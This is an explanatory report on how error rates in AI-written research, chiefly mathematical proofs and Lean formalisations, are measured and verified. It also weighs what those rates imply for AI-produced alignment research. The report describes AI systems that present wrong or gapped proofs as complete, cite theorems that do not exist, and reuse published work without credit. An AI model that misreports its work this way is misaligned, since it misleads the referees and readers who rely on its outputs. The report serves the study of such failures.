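# Error rates and verification in machine-generated science, and what they imply for AI-produced alignment research

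## What counts as an error, and how an error rate is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce scientific research in four main forms. Language models write mathematical proofs, some in ordinary prose and some in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In self-driving laboratories, software chooses a chemistry experiment, robots carry it out, and software interprets the result. Other systems search literature and data for hypotheses worth testing. AI scientist systems, also built on language models, take an idea through experiments to a written paper. AI systems have also begun to do some alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and on finding out whether they do. A mistake in this research could lead people to trust a system they should not.

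Subtle errors matter most here. They leave an output looking complete and correct to a competent reader who does not check it in depth. A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects a research output, such as refereeing, formal proof checking or replication (independently repeating the work to see whether it gives the same result). An error rate is the share of outputs, or of single claims inside them, that somebody found wrong. It is difficult to measure mostly because it depends on somebody finding the errors.

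### Five kinds of error

Suppose a company asks an AI system whether a certain additive makes its batteries last longer at room temperature, and the system reports a 20% gain. The claim may be false because the additive does nothing and a faulty charger wore out the untreated cells. The claim may be true but lack valid support, if the additive works but the treated and untreated cells came from different factories, so the comparison could not have shown that it works. The result may be correct but not answer the company's question, if the system ran its tests at 60 °C. The report may present the finding as new when a 1998 patent already contains it. Or the report may misstate the method, giving 20% as the average of five runs when it was the best of the five.

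Errors other than false claims can take the most effort to catch. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics system built on its Gemini model, on 700 conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, judged 63 of the answers technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős had meant. In the other 50, Aletheia had usually misinterpreted a technical term; sometimes the database, or Erdős's own paper, had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. The experts then spent longer searching the literature for earlier solutions than checking the mathematics. One problem had already been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, and the count of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five. A computer check of the proofs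 would not have shown that an answer addressed the wrong problem or was already known.

Invalid support also takes a typical form. In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems research problems that they have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which reports on the second round, describes solutions that covered the routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the result. As for misreported methods, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026) traced numbers in AI-written papers back to the files of the systems that wrote them. About four in five of the numbers that lacked proper support did exist in those files, but came from a different experiment, metric or run.

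### Visible failure

When a system returns no answer, the user can see that it failed, and so loses some time but is not misled. Aletheia's designers intended it to fail this way. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports how two versions of the system did on First Proof's first ten problems in February 2026. On four problems, both versions either printed "No solution found" or ran out of time. Each version offered solutions to the other six, and each still got at least one wrong. One version's proof for problem 7 relied on a divisibility claim that fails without an extra assumption, and the other version read a term in problem 5 in an archaic sense.

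Scoring rules can encourage systems to show that they have failed by leaving a problem blank, rather than submit a wrong solution. First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks for wrong solutions in its third round, in October 2026, while a blank scored zero. Under the more usual rule, wrong answers and blanks both score zero, so a system loses nothing by guessing, and the referee has to spend time reading the guess.

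### Why published rates do not line up

Error rates for AI research differ in the unit counted. If each claim in a paper has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, then a paper with fifty claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^50). The same papers can therefore have a 1% error rate per claim and about a 40% error rate per paper. Aletheia's results on First Proof also depend on the unit. It answered six of the ten problems, and a majority of the experts accepted the better of its two attempts at each one. Its success rate was therefore six out of six for problems answered, six out of ten for problems posed, and nine out of twelve when every attempt is counted.

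The choice of denominator changes the rate even more. In the Erdős run, 212 of Aletheia's 700 responses passed its verifier, a component that checks its proofs and screens out the ones that look wrong. The mathematicians could settle 200 of those as right or wrong. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, and the 13 useful answers were among the 63. Those 13 are 1.9% of the problems attempted, 6.5% of the answers graded, and 21% of the technically correct ones. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that even the 1.9% is not a success rate, because the 13 mix new solutions with results that were already in the literature, and because "open" in the database did not mean that anyone had established the problem was unsolved.

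Feng and colleagues reported how many results remained at each stage of filtering, but often only the final selection is published. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 results. Four days later Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and fourteen that had needed repairs. The withdrawals are under 1% of the results, which would be an excellent error rate for new mathematics, but the figure leaves out errors in the unreleased attempts, since OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and selected what to release. It also counts only the errors found by then, and the number found that early depends partly on how many people have read the proofs.

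A measured error rate also depends on who judges the work. By the time OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) appeared, the company had changed its verdict on one of its ten proofs from likely correct to wrong, following the organisers' commentary and outside analysis. Experts can also agree on the mathematics but disagree on the verdict. Of the seven who read Aletheia's better solution to problem 8, none found an error, but two called it incomplete because a key step lacked detail, while the other five called it correct. When the judge is a language model, the choice of model can greatly affect the result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-graded a sample of 30 papers from a benchmark in which one such judge had passed only 21 of 135 AI-written papers for integrity. Their judge, which used a different model and different surrounding software, passed twice as many of the 30 as the first had.

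Finally, error rates go out of date quickly as models improve. OpenAI's entry and an academic system called ProofCouncil each solved two more problems in First Proof's October 2026 round than in its June round, reaching seven and nine out of ten respectively. Some of that gain may come from the new problems and the changed marking, so *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two rounds. Still, an error rate from early 2026 describes models that the leading laboratories have since replaced. The kinds of error found then are probably a better guide to current models than the percentages.

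### Miss rate and false alarm rate

A check can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Readers of accepted research most want to know how much of it is wrong, which depends on both rates and on the share of outputs that were wrong before the check.

Suppose a check catches 80% of false claims and rejects 5% of true ones, so its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 5%. Given 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false, it passes 40 false claims and 760 true ones, so 5% of the claims that pass are wrong. Given 1,000 claims from a worse source, of which 600 are false, it passes 120 false claims and 380 true ones, so 24% of the claims that pass are wrong.

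| | 20% false at the start | 60% false at the start |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that pass | 40 of 200 | 120 of 600 |
| True claims that pass | 760 of 800 | 380 of 400 |
| All claims that pass | 800 | 500 |
| Wrong claims among those that pass | 5% | 24% |

With the same check, the share of accepted claims that are wrong is now almost five times as high. If p is the share of claims that are false before checking, m the share of false claims the check misses, and a the share of true claims it wrongly rejects, then the share of accepted claims that are wrong is pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − a)). To bring that share back to 5% for the worse source, the check would have to catch about 97% of false claims instead of 80%.

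When errors are rare, most of the claims a check rejects can be true. If only 2% of the 1,000 claims are false, the same check rejects 65, of which 49 are true. Nearly all the accepted claims are now correct, but three-quarters of the rejections are mistaken, and a person who has to follow up each one may well stop doing so.

Doctors have long known this about diagnostic tests, and John Ioannidis applied the same reasoning to human research in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). The chance that a finding is true depends on how likely it was before the study, as well as on the study's statistical power and significance threshold. The arithmetic assumes that the check's two rates stay the same when the starting share changes. Medical statisticians usually treat them as stable, though *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that they can shift in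 practice. In AI research, they could shift as models improve. A better model makes fewer errors, but those that remain may be the hardest to see, in which case the miss rate rises as the error rate falls.

Measuring a verifier's miss rate requires knowing which errors it caught as well as which it missed, so grading only the accepted outputs is not enough. In the Erdős run, the mathematicians found 137 flawed answers among those that Aletheia's verifier had accepted, but they lacked the time to grade the 488 responses that never reached them. We therefore don't know how many wrong proofs the verifier stopped, or how many correct ones.

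The usual way around the problem is to plant errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best reviewer missed 29% of the errors and the worst missed 70%. Seven errors were missed by all the reviewers, and each was an omission, where Litvak had deleted information instead of altering it. Planted errors can be very small. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gives the example of an astronomy paper that quotes an earlier result as 16.5% instead of 14.3%, with the citation unchanged. A reviewer who doesn't already know the figure would have to open the cited paper to notice the error.

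Litvak did not measure false alarms. Catch rates and false-alarm rates have to be reported together, because a reviewer that objected to every sentence would catch most planted errors. Some models come close to this. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three freely downloadable models whether published articles from eight journals contained "clear errors" of method. Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal. The other two answered yes for 58% of the articles in the humanities journal. Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand and found two where the alleged error was plausible, both too complex to be sure about. These models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may be more discriminating.

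### The human baseline

Human papers contain errors too, and more than most readers would guess. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 model and ran it on 2,500 published papers from three leading AI venues, all of which had already passed peer review. One pass of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and text that contradicted a table. A second pass tried to weed out false alarms. The checker flagged 4.66 mistakes per paper on average, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. (The second figure adds little to the first. Mistakes scattered at random with that average would leave only about one paper in a hundred clean.)

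The researchers then checked 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%) as real mistakes. Many of the other flags came from errors in converting the PDF files, such as a lost square-root sign. The 83.2% is the precision of the checker's flags. It doesn't give the false alarm rate, which would require a count of the correct passages that the checker left alone. The checker also caught 60% of the 90 errors that the team planted in five of its own papers. Together, these results suggest roughly six or seven real mistakes per paper, though planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

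Most of the mistakes were minor. The human reviewers classed 86 of the 263 as substantive, meaning that they could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. That share is probably too high for papers in general, because the team picked the 60 papers from those in which the checker had already flagged a potentially substantive mistake. Across the full collection, the checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. In one of the worst cases, a paper on optimal control, a single invalid step in probability theory undid three of the four main theoretical results.

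If nearly every refereed human paper contains some mistake, we learn very little about an AI-written paper from knowing only that it contains one. A fair comparison would check both kinds of paper the same way and count substantive mistakes separately from minor ones.

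## Mathematical proofs written in prose and refereed by experts

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary prose and formulas, and expert referees check whether each step follows from earlier steps or from published results. Referees usually also judge whether the result is new and whether the author has credited earlier work. The best evidence on how AI-written proofs fare under this check comes from First Proof's second batch, in June 2026, because experts graded every solution the AI systems submitted, including the bad ones.

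### How the second batch worked

First Proof's first batch, in February 2026, had been a loose experiment in which the organisers published ten problems, let anyone try them for a week, and did not grade the answers. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet and couldn't always tell how much the AI had done alone. OpenAI said its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful in earlier attempts. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, an article in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, describes this as strictly against the project's rules.

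For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. Abouzaid and colleagues report that they collected problems that mathematicians had solved in at most eight pages but not published, and that an expert refereed each human solution. The contributors then tried their problems on several models, including GPT-5.5 at its high settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems in the benchmark. The error rates below therefore apply to problems that the models of that spring could not solve quickly. Easier problems would probably give lower rates.

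Four systems took part. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times, usually to have it check and revise its own drafts. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot Harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors, so the referees had 39 solutions to grade.

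Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. The solutions were labeled with animal names, and the referees did not know which system had written which. Two or three referees graded each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The editors combined the reports into one verdict, and a solution passed if that verdict was essentially flawless or minor revisions.

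The line between minor and major revisions separated passes from failures. When referees were unsure how to classify a mathematical gap, the organisers told them to call the revisions minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the gap so completely that nobody would need to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible solution could not rank below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

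| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 17 of 39 | $9,116 |

Technical faults partly explain some of these scores. The Momus team found signs that a timeout or similar fault had corrupted at least four of the system's calls. ProofCouncil might otherwise have earned a seventh pass, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 6 was essentially flawless and ProofCouncil did at least as well as that model on every other problem.

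Extra checking inside a harness did not always increase the number of correct proofs. The UCLA harness cost about 40 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone and produced passing proofs for the same five problems. ProofCouncil did better, solving two problems that its base model got wrong.

A pass also did not mean that a journal would accept the solution. The referees agreed that the UCLA harness's answer to problem 7 was mathematically correct but too long and too badly written to publish. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), a news report in *Nature*, includes an early look by the ProofCouncil team at the three problems that no system solved. The systems sometimes lacked one unexpected idea and sometimes had the right approach but could not complete the details.

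### Failures that looked like proofs

A solution that includes a clear statement of its gaps does not mislead readers. Five of the 19 rejected solutions included a statement that they had a gap, according to the editors' summaries: ProofCouncil's on problem 4, the UCLA harness's on problem 5, and Momus's on problems 2, 5 and 9. Momus's solution to problem 9 was labeled partial at the start but then written mostly as if it were complete. The other 14 rejected solutions, and the three that needed major revisions, were wrong or incomplete without a clear warning.

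Of the 39 solutions, therefore, 17 passed, 5 were presented as partial, and 17 failed without being presented as partial. Half of the 34 solutions not presented as partial failed: 2 of 8 from ProofCouncil, 4 of 9 from the UCLA harness, 5 of 10 from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and 6 of 7 from Momus. The classification of one or two of these 17 failures is debatable, since Momus's answer to problem 4 contained some hints that it had gone wrong.

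ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was the only system that never acknowledged a gap in its proofs, and its instructions may partly explain this. The prompt OpenAI supplied included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved" and gave the model no way to report a partial result.

Some of the 17 failures were easy to notice. Momus began its answer to problem 4 with two inequalities that fail a simple scaling test, because multiplying every length by c multiplies one side by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. On problems 1 and 8, it tried to prove the opposite of the right answer. Other failures would have been much harder to notice, and three of them show how such errors can arise.

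The most brazen answer was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's to problem 4, which came from Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The problem concerns maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that don't enlarge the area of any surface. Let the side lengths of the first box be R₁ to R₄ and those of the second S₁ to S₄, from shortest to longest. The task is to show that there is a constant k such that, for any such map with R₁ ≤ kS₁, either R₃R₄ > kS₃S₄ or R₁R₂R₃R₄ > kS₁S₂^(1/2)S₃^(3/2)S₄. So if the first box is too thin in one direction, it must be larger in others.

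ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to this statement and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. The paper exists and covers a closely related subject, but it contains no such theorem. The rest of the solution was a trivial derivation of the desired result from the cited theorem, and a reader who checked only that derivation would have found nothing wrong. The attribution was plausible because Guth had proved the result years earlier in an unpublished paper. All three referees caught the fabricated citation.

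The error in problem 5 was in a single word. The problem is to determine whether a heat equation with random noise, and an extra push wherever the temperature is zero, can have more than one invariant measure. An invariant measure is a probability distribution over the system's possible states that stays the same over time. The answer is no. One such measure was already known, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro tried to rule out a second by showing that, from any starting state, the system would never land in a set of states to which the known measure gives probability zero.

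The theorem that the solution cited establishes this property only for "almost every" starting state, but the solution used it for every one. "Almost every" allows exceptions, as long as the known measure gives the exceptional states a total probability of zero. A second invariant measure could give those states all of its probability, so by misquoting the theorem, the solution assumed away the hard part of the problem. The solution had identified this property as the "key point". The editors thought that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error.

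ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's conclusion was still true, and ProofCouncil gave a valid proof of it that the referees found novel. A grader who compared only the final answers would have marked both solutions correct. The developers of another system, Ansatz, used a language model to grade their third-batch results in roughly this way. Their paper, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), notes that such grades are not reviews of the proofs.

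In problem 3, the UCLA harness relied on a false lemma (an intermediate result). Suppose some non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is included independently with probability p. The question is which values of p guarantee that the included total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. This condition fails at p = 0.4, for example. With three equal weights, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two are included, which has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, less than the required 0.4. Similar examples rule out every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1.

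The inequality is hard to prove for small values of p. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, could prove it for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by linking it to a conjecture that is almost 40 years old. They suspect that proving it up to 1/3 may be about as hard as settling the conjecture. The UCLA harness handled the easy cases correctly, then relied on a "comparison theorem" that it presented as a consequence of published work. The referees could not find the theorem in the cited sources, and they found an explicit counterexample to it.

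ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the harness's base model, made a similar move in its own solution and claimed to prove the inequality for the whole range of p up to 1/3. The referees noted that a slightly weaker version of its comparison lemma would yield a form of another open conjecture. An expert had reason to be suspicious before finding the faulty step, because the solution claimed much more than specialists had proved. ProofCouncil made a narrower claim, proving the inequality for two families of values, p = 1/k and p = 2/k (with k at least 6 in the second). The referees judged this proof correct and partly new, although it left most small values of p unsettled.

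All three errors fit the pattern the referees described, in which a proof handles routine steps carefully but merely asserts the hardest one. According to the editors' summaries, eight of the 17 unadmitted failures, including all five of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's, had a citation in place of the missing argument. On problem 8, ProofCouncil gave two references for a supposedly known fact, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but after a lot of thought they had only some ideas for proving it. On problem 10, Momus invented a definition and cited a paper that predated the general concept.

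A referee with little time should probably start with the hardest step and open any source the solution cites there. This would quickly expose an invented theorem. The error in problem 5 would take more care to catch, because the cited result was real and the referee would have to compare its exact wording with how the solution used it.

### Correct proofs that omit credit

A proof can be logically correct and still mislead readers about where its ideas came from. Three systems solved problem 2, all by adapting the same published proof. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently settled how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band (a loop with a half-twist). Its length must be more than √3 times its width. For First Proof he posed a variant in which the band consists of triangles that change shape in a prescribed way.

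ProofCouncil's solution followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places, reusing its terminology and even its labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The UCLA harness also reused the labels, and it cited two much older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's, which one referee called "pretty shocking". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper, but only as background to the half of its solution that drew less on it. All three solutions passed, though the editors wrote that a journal would probably have immediately rejected ProofCouncil's if a human had submitted it.

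The missing credit matters for judging what the systems can do. Schwartz estimated that a good graduate student who knew his earlier solution could solve the variant fairly quickly, but someone who didn't might need years. A reader unaware of his paper could easily mistake the AI solutions for work that might take a person years.

Abouzaid and colleagues list citation problems for 24 of the 39 solutions. In 13 of these, at least one citation was wrong, was invented or did not support the claim, even though the harnesses included attempts to check citations. On problem 1, referees objected that two solutions did not mention the logician Turetsky, whose technique they had probably used.

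Complaints continued in August 2026, when OpenAI announced ten results from Astra, a stronger model then in development. Each result solved or advanced a long-standing open problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that some mathematicians accused the company of research misconduct, and described the model as far behind humans in academic rigour.

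### How reliable and how costly the referees were

The organisers did not plant errors in the second batch, so nobody knows the referees' miss rate. Some evidence suggests the rate was low. At least two specialists refereed each solution, and they could compare it with the human solution. The editors' summaries describe only one real dispute over a verdict, which was about whether to reject ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 or ask for major revisions, and the answer would have failed either way.

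But First Proof compressed review into two days, while a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more to review, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. One referee rated the UCLA harness's solution to problem 6 essentially flawless but warned that its tangled technical arguments were "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Agreement between referees is weaker evidence when they all find the text hard to read.

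Even slow human review can miss serious errors. Quanta Magazine reports that an AI system found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Thirty years after the paper appeared, mathematicians now think it is wrong, and it may be one reason they had struggled to find the object themselves.

Refereeing the batch took thirty experts two days, which is up to 60 person-days, or about a day and a half for each solution. First Proof gave each referee modest research funding. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading AI solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its solutions for an average of about $12 each, far less than the cost of the expert time needed to referee one.

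### The third batch

Stronger models did better in October 2026. The third batch again had ten unpublished problems and about thirty referees, but the human solutions could now be up to twelve pages long. The referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution passed if its average was at least 0.5. *From Solvers to Research* notes that a partial result scored zero, the same as a blank answer, if the system acknowledged that it was partial.

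ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra and several other models, produced passing solutions to nine problems at a total cost of $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone produced seven for $36. MerLean, an academic harness that also used GPT-6 Astra, produced four. The harness apparently prevented the model from reaching correct solutions that it could have produced alone. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the base models for all five systems, including Humanize, which ran on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download. Humanize cost about $2,000 to run, and all its submissions contained major errors.

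*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that Anthropic's Siege, which used Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. For a reader deciding which proofs to trust, three correct out of five attempts would be a more useful figure than the overall score of three out of ten, which is much lower than MerLean's. We don't know how many of the five declined problems Siege could have solved.

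GPT-6 Astra passed seven of ten problems, which is a small sample. If the problems were drawn at random from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate on that pool would be about 35% to 93%. A difference of two problems between systems or batches could easily be luck.

The proofs were still weaker in citation and exposition than in correctness. First Proof reports that frontier models cited earlier work substantially better than before, but the referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and in seven of ProofCouncil's. Although ProofCouncil nearly solved the benchmark, a third of its responses received negative scores for exposition, and its proofs were often unpleasant to check.

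### Open problems and the Erdős episodes

First Proof's referees already knew the right answers, but referees judging a proof of an open problem don't have that help. Aletheia's Erdős run suggests that errors can be common in such proofs. Of the answers that mathematicians could judge conclusively, 68.5% were fundamentally flawed, and most of the rest answered a question Erdős had not meant. That failure rate is higher than in First Proof's second batch, but the problems, models and grading rules all differed, and both sets of models are now old.

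An earlier episode shows that an answer can be correct without being a new discovery. In October 2025 an OpenAI researcher announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Topfi's *OpenAI Researcher's GPT-5 Math Breakthrough Claim Retracted After Community Criticism* reports that the claim was soon withdrawn after criticism from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and others. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions, which was still useful because the database listed the problems as open. Catching the mistake took someone who knew the literature, since refereeing the proofs line by line would not have revealed it.

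Announcements of successes also don't show how often the same system fails. To measure this, Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, fixed a list of 68 open Erdős problems in advance and gave five AI models $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. The test accepts only proofs in Lean, so it doesn't measure how often the models would have written a convincing but wrong proof in prose. Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty, so the success rate across the whole database of Erdős problems would probably be higher than 3%.

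Some new results need very little refereeing. The same paper mentions the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about systems of polynomial equations. Levent Alpöge presented it in July 2026 and said he had discovered it using Claude Fable 5. The counterexample is explicit, so a reader can check it by calculation without following how the model found it. Readers usually have no such direct check for a proof that something holds in every case.

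### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, far more mathematics than referees could read quickly. An unreleased model wrote them. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and claimed special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* on 7 October that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

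By then OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, along with a construction that the other two depended on. Readers of those two could have checked every new step in them and still missed the error if they had taken the construction on trust.

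Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, which is only a minimum for the error rate. It leaves out the answers that OpenAI chose not to publish, and it counts only withdrawals, though a proof that needed repair was also wrong or incomplete when it first appeared. Adding the 14 proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October brings the number with known faults to 17. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics, and some may have been minor. But First Proof's referees would have had to decide whether each repair was small enough for the proof to pass, and nobody has applied that test to OpenAI's manuscripts.

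More faults may emerge as people read further, since a single day was enough to find one sign error but far too short to check the rest. First Proof's referees spent up to a day and a half on each solution, which could be at most twelve pages long. At a day and a half each, 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 expert-days, even if two or three suitable referees were available for every topic.

Readers also had little information about how the model reached its results. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. It supplied complete Lean proofs, which a computer can check, for 42% of the results. Readers have to rely mainly on the prose to check the rest.

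## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

With a Lean proof, nobody has to referee the argument line by line, but people still have to check that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. Most of the errors researchers have measured in AI-written Lean code are mismatches between the two.

### How Lean checks a proof

An author, human or AI, writes both the theorem and its proof as code. Here is a very short example:

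```
theorem one_plus_zero : 1 + 0 = 1 := rfl
```

The theorem's name comes first, the statement follows the colon, and the proof follows `:=`. The proof here, `rfl`, is the rule that everything equals itself. It works because both sides of the equation compute to 1.

For longer proofs, authors usually write commands such as "simplify this expression" or "use induction". Software called the elaborator expands these into a complete proof in Lean's underlying logic and passes it to a small program called the kernel, which checks each inference. For example, a proof that A implies B works like a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. When a later step uses this function, the kernel checks that the input is a proof of A. If the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so readers don't have to trust the elaborator or the AI that wrote the code.

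The kernel's check also depends on axioms, which are assumptions Lean accepts without proof. Mathematicians normally allow three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem relies on.

Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, finds some reassurance about Lean's logic in a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into this kind of logic, and a version of the logic back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) has since established a closer match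 by proving that, for a broad class of statements about numbers and sets of numbers, Lean's logic and the extended set theory prove exactly the same ones. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore mean a contradiction in that set theory, which would surprise mathematicians far more than a bug in a program.

### A wrong statement that compiles

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Here are two attempts to state it in Lean:

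```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, x > 0 → y > 0 → z > 0 → n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ℕ is the set of natural numbers, which in Lean includes zero. The first line is correct. The second is false because it doesn't require x, y and z to be positive, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a similar example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging claims that Lean has verified a theorem.

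Lean accepts both lines as statements because both are well-formed, but it cannot check whether they match what the author meant. The second line is false when x, y and z are all zero, and the kernel would accept this as a valid refutation. An AI system asked to prove or disprove the second line could therefore produce a verified "disproof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

An incorrect formal translation of a theorem can also be trivially true. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set reaches a maximum. In the correct translation, there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y. If the translator swaps the order of the quantifiers, the statement becomes that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as large as at y. Choosing x = y proves this immediately, without showing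 that the function reaches a maximum. Benchmarks that test whether AI systems can prove a given formal statement would count this proof as a success.

### How often translations go wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often AI systems mistranslate statements into Lean. They gave 227 statements from university textbooks to a system built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and try again after an error. Its translations of 198 statements (87.2%) compiled. Two language models then compared each translation with the original, and both accepted 131 (57.7% of the 227).

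Three human reviewers read the other 67 translations that had compiled, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong. At least 27% of all the translations that compiled therefore had the wrong meaning. An expert also checked 70 of the 131 translations that both models had accepted and found errors in 3. If the rest of the 131 had errors at the same rate, about 30% of all the translations that compiled would be wrong.

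Lean's error messages accounted for most of the increase in translations that compiled, but nearly half of the extra translations failed the test of meaning. The error messages may have contributed to these failures, because a model that keeps changing a statement until it compiles can end up with a different theorem.

Stronger models do much better. With GPT-5.2 as the only judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of the statements accepted after a single attempt, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 itself. The judge rejected 54 of the two models' translations, but a further review found real translation errors in only four, or about 1% of the roughly 430 translations that compiled. Most of the other 50 rejections were false alarms. The true error rate may be somewhat higher, because nobody reviewed the accepted translations in the same way and Claude Opus 5.5 helped review translations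 that included its own.

Zhang and colleagues also flagged 18 of the 227 original statements (8%), either because they were false as printed in the textbooks or because they had lost context during extraction. Even a perfect translation of these statements would give the wrong theorem.

### The Lean code in OpenAI's release

Buzzard applied his guide to OpenAI's October release. About 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered everything. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes it as covering "many of the proofs" and says OpenAI will add more. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published the release before some of the formal proofs were finished.

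One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers that an impressive achievement, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled might wrongly conclude that Lean had verified the conjecture.

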